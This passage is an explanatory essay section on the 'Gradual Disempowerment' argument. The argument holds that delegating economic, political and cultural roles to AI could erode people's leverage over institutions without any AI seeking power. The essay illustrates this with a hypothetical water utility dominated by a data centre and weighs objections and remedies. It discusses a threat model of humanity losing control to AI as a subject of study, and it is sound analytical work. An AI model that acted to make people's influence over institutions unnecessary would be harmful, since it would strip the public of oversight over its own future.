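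### Institutions that no longer need people

The losses described so far affect particular people or firms. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many sensible decisions to delegate could together leave humanity with little influence over its own future, even if no AI system seeks power or disobeys anyone.

It starts from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they can't function without them. Firms need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can strike, resign or refuse an order. Ideas spread only if people find them worth repeating. People influence these institutions deliberately by voting and shopping, but the institutions' need for human labour and thought also protects people without anyone intending it.

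The next step is that AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in each of these roles. Competition pushes institutions to use it, because firms that keep human planners lose customers and states that restrict AI fall behind their rivals. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to serve them. These effects reinforce one another, since companies that earn money without workers can spend it on lobbying, and governments that depend on those companies for revenue have a reason to listen. By the time people object, they may be unable to change course.

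At the water utility, residents currently pay the bills and elect the board, and some of them repair the pumps. Suppose that agents take over the planning, robots take over the repairs, and a data centre buys so much water that it provides 80 per cent of the utility's income. The residents can still vote, but a board that ignores Hillside now risks only part of the remaining 20 per cent, while one that displeases the data centre's owner could bankrupt the utility. The data centre's needs now shape which goals the board can afford, even though nobody has taken the choice of goals away from the residents.

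Models offer some support for the economic part of this story. In Restrepo's model, people's share of income falls towards zero as computing power grows, although their wages end up no lower than before. People could live well and still have little economic weight. Catalini and colleagues warn of a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output grows rapidly while people's control over it declines, but they think societies can avoid this by investing enough in people's ability to check what agents do.

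The first step of the argument is open to doubt, because slaves and serfs did work their societies depended on and it didn't get them good treatment. Being needed helps people only if they can refuse to work. Defenders of the argument can accept this and claim more narrowly that the power to refuse is one protection among several, and that AI would remove it.

Institutions also look after many people whose work they don't need. Rich countries spend a great deal on pensioners, and on children who will not pay taxes for years. Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning suggests that those groups can count on relatives, and on workers and taxpayers who expect to grow old themselves, whereas AI could make nearly everyone's work unnecessary at once. But pensioners also vote, and automation doesn't take away votes. The dispute then depends on whether voters can still influence governments after losing their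 economic power. The nearest precedent is states that live on oil instead of taxes. Many of them are autocracies, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

Perhaps the best reason for optimism is that people will have agents too. A resident's agent could read every page of the utility's accounts, find that Hillside is losing out, and organise the neighbours, which few residents have time to do now. Delegation would then give people more influence over public goals. Kulveit and colleagues reply that institutions won't necessarily serve the public just because each AI system is loyal to its user. The data centre would also have agents working for it, probably more than the residents had. Whether residents gained or lost would depend on how unequal the two sides were, and on whether the law let them use money and computing power to gain influence over the board.

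A government could also decide to protect people's influence before they lose their leverage, for example by giving residents a veto over changes to the utility's goals. Competition makes this harder for a state than for a local monopoly, because investors can move to another country but Hillside's residents can't switch water companies. Researchers could test part of the argument without waiting for advanced AI. They could compare towns where one highly automated employer pays most of the taxes with similar towns that depend on many residents' wages, and see whose councils act more often on what residents say they want.
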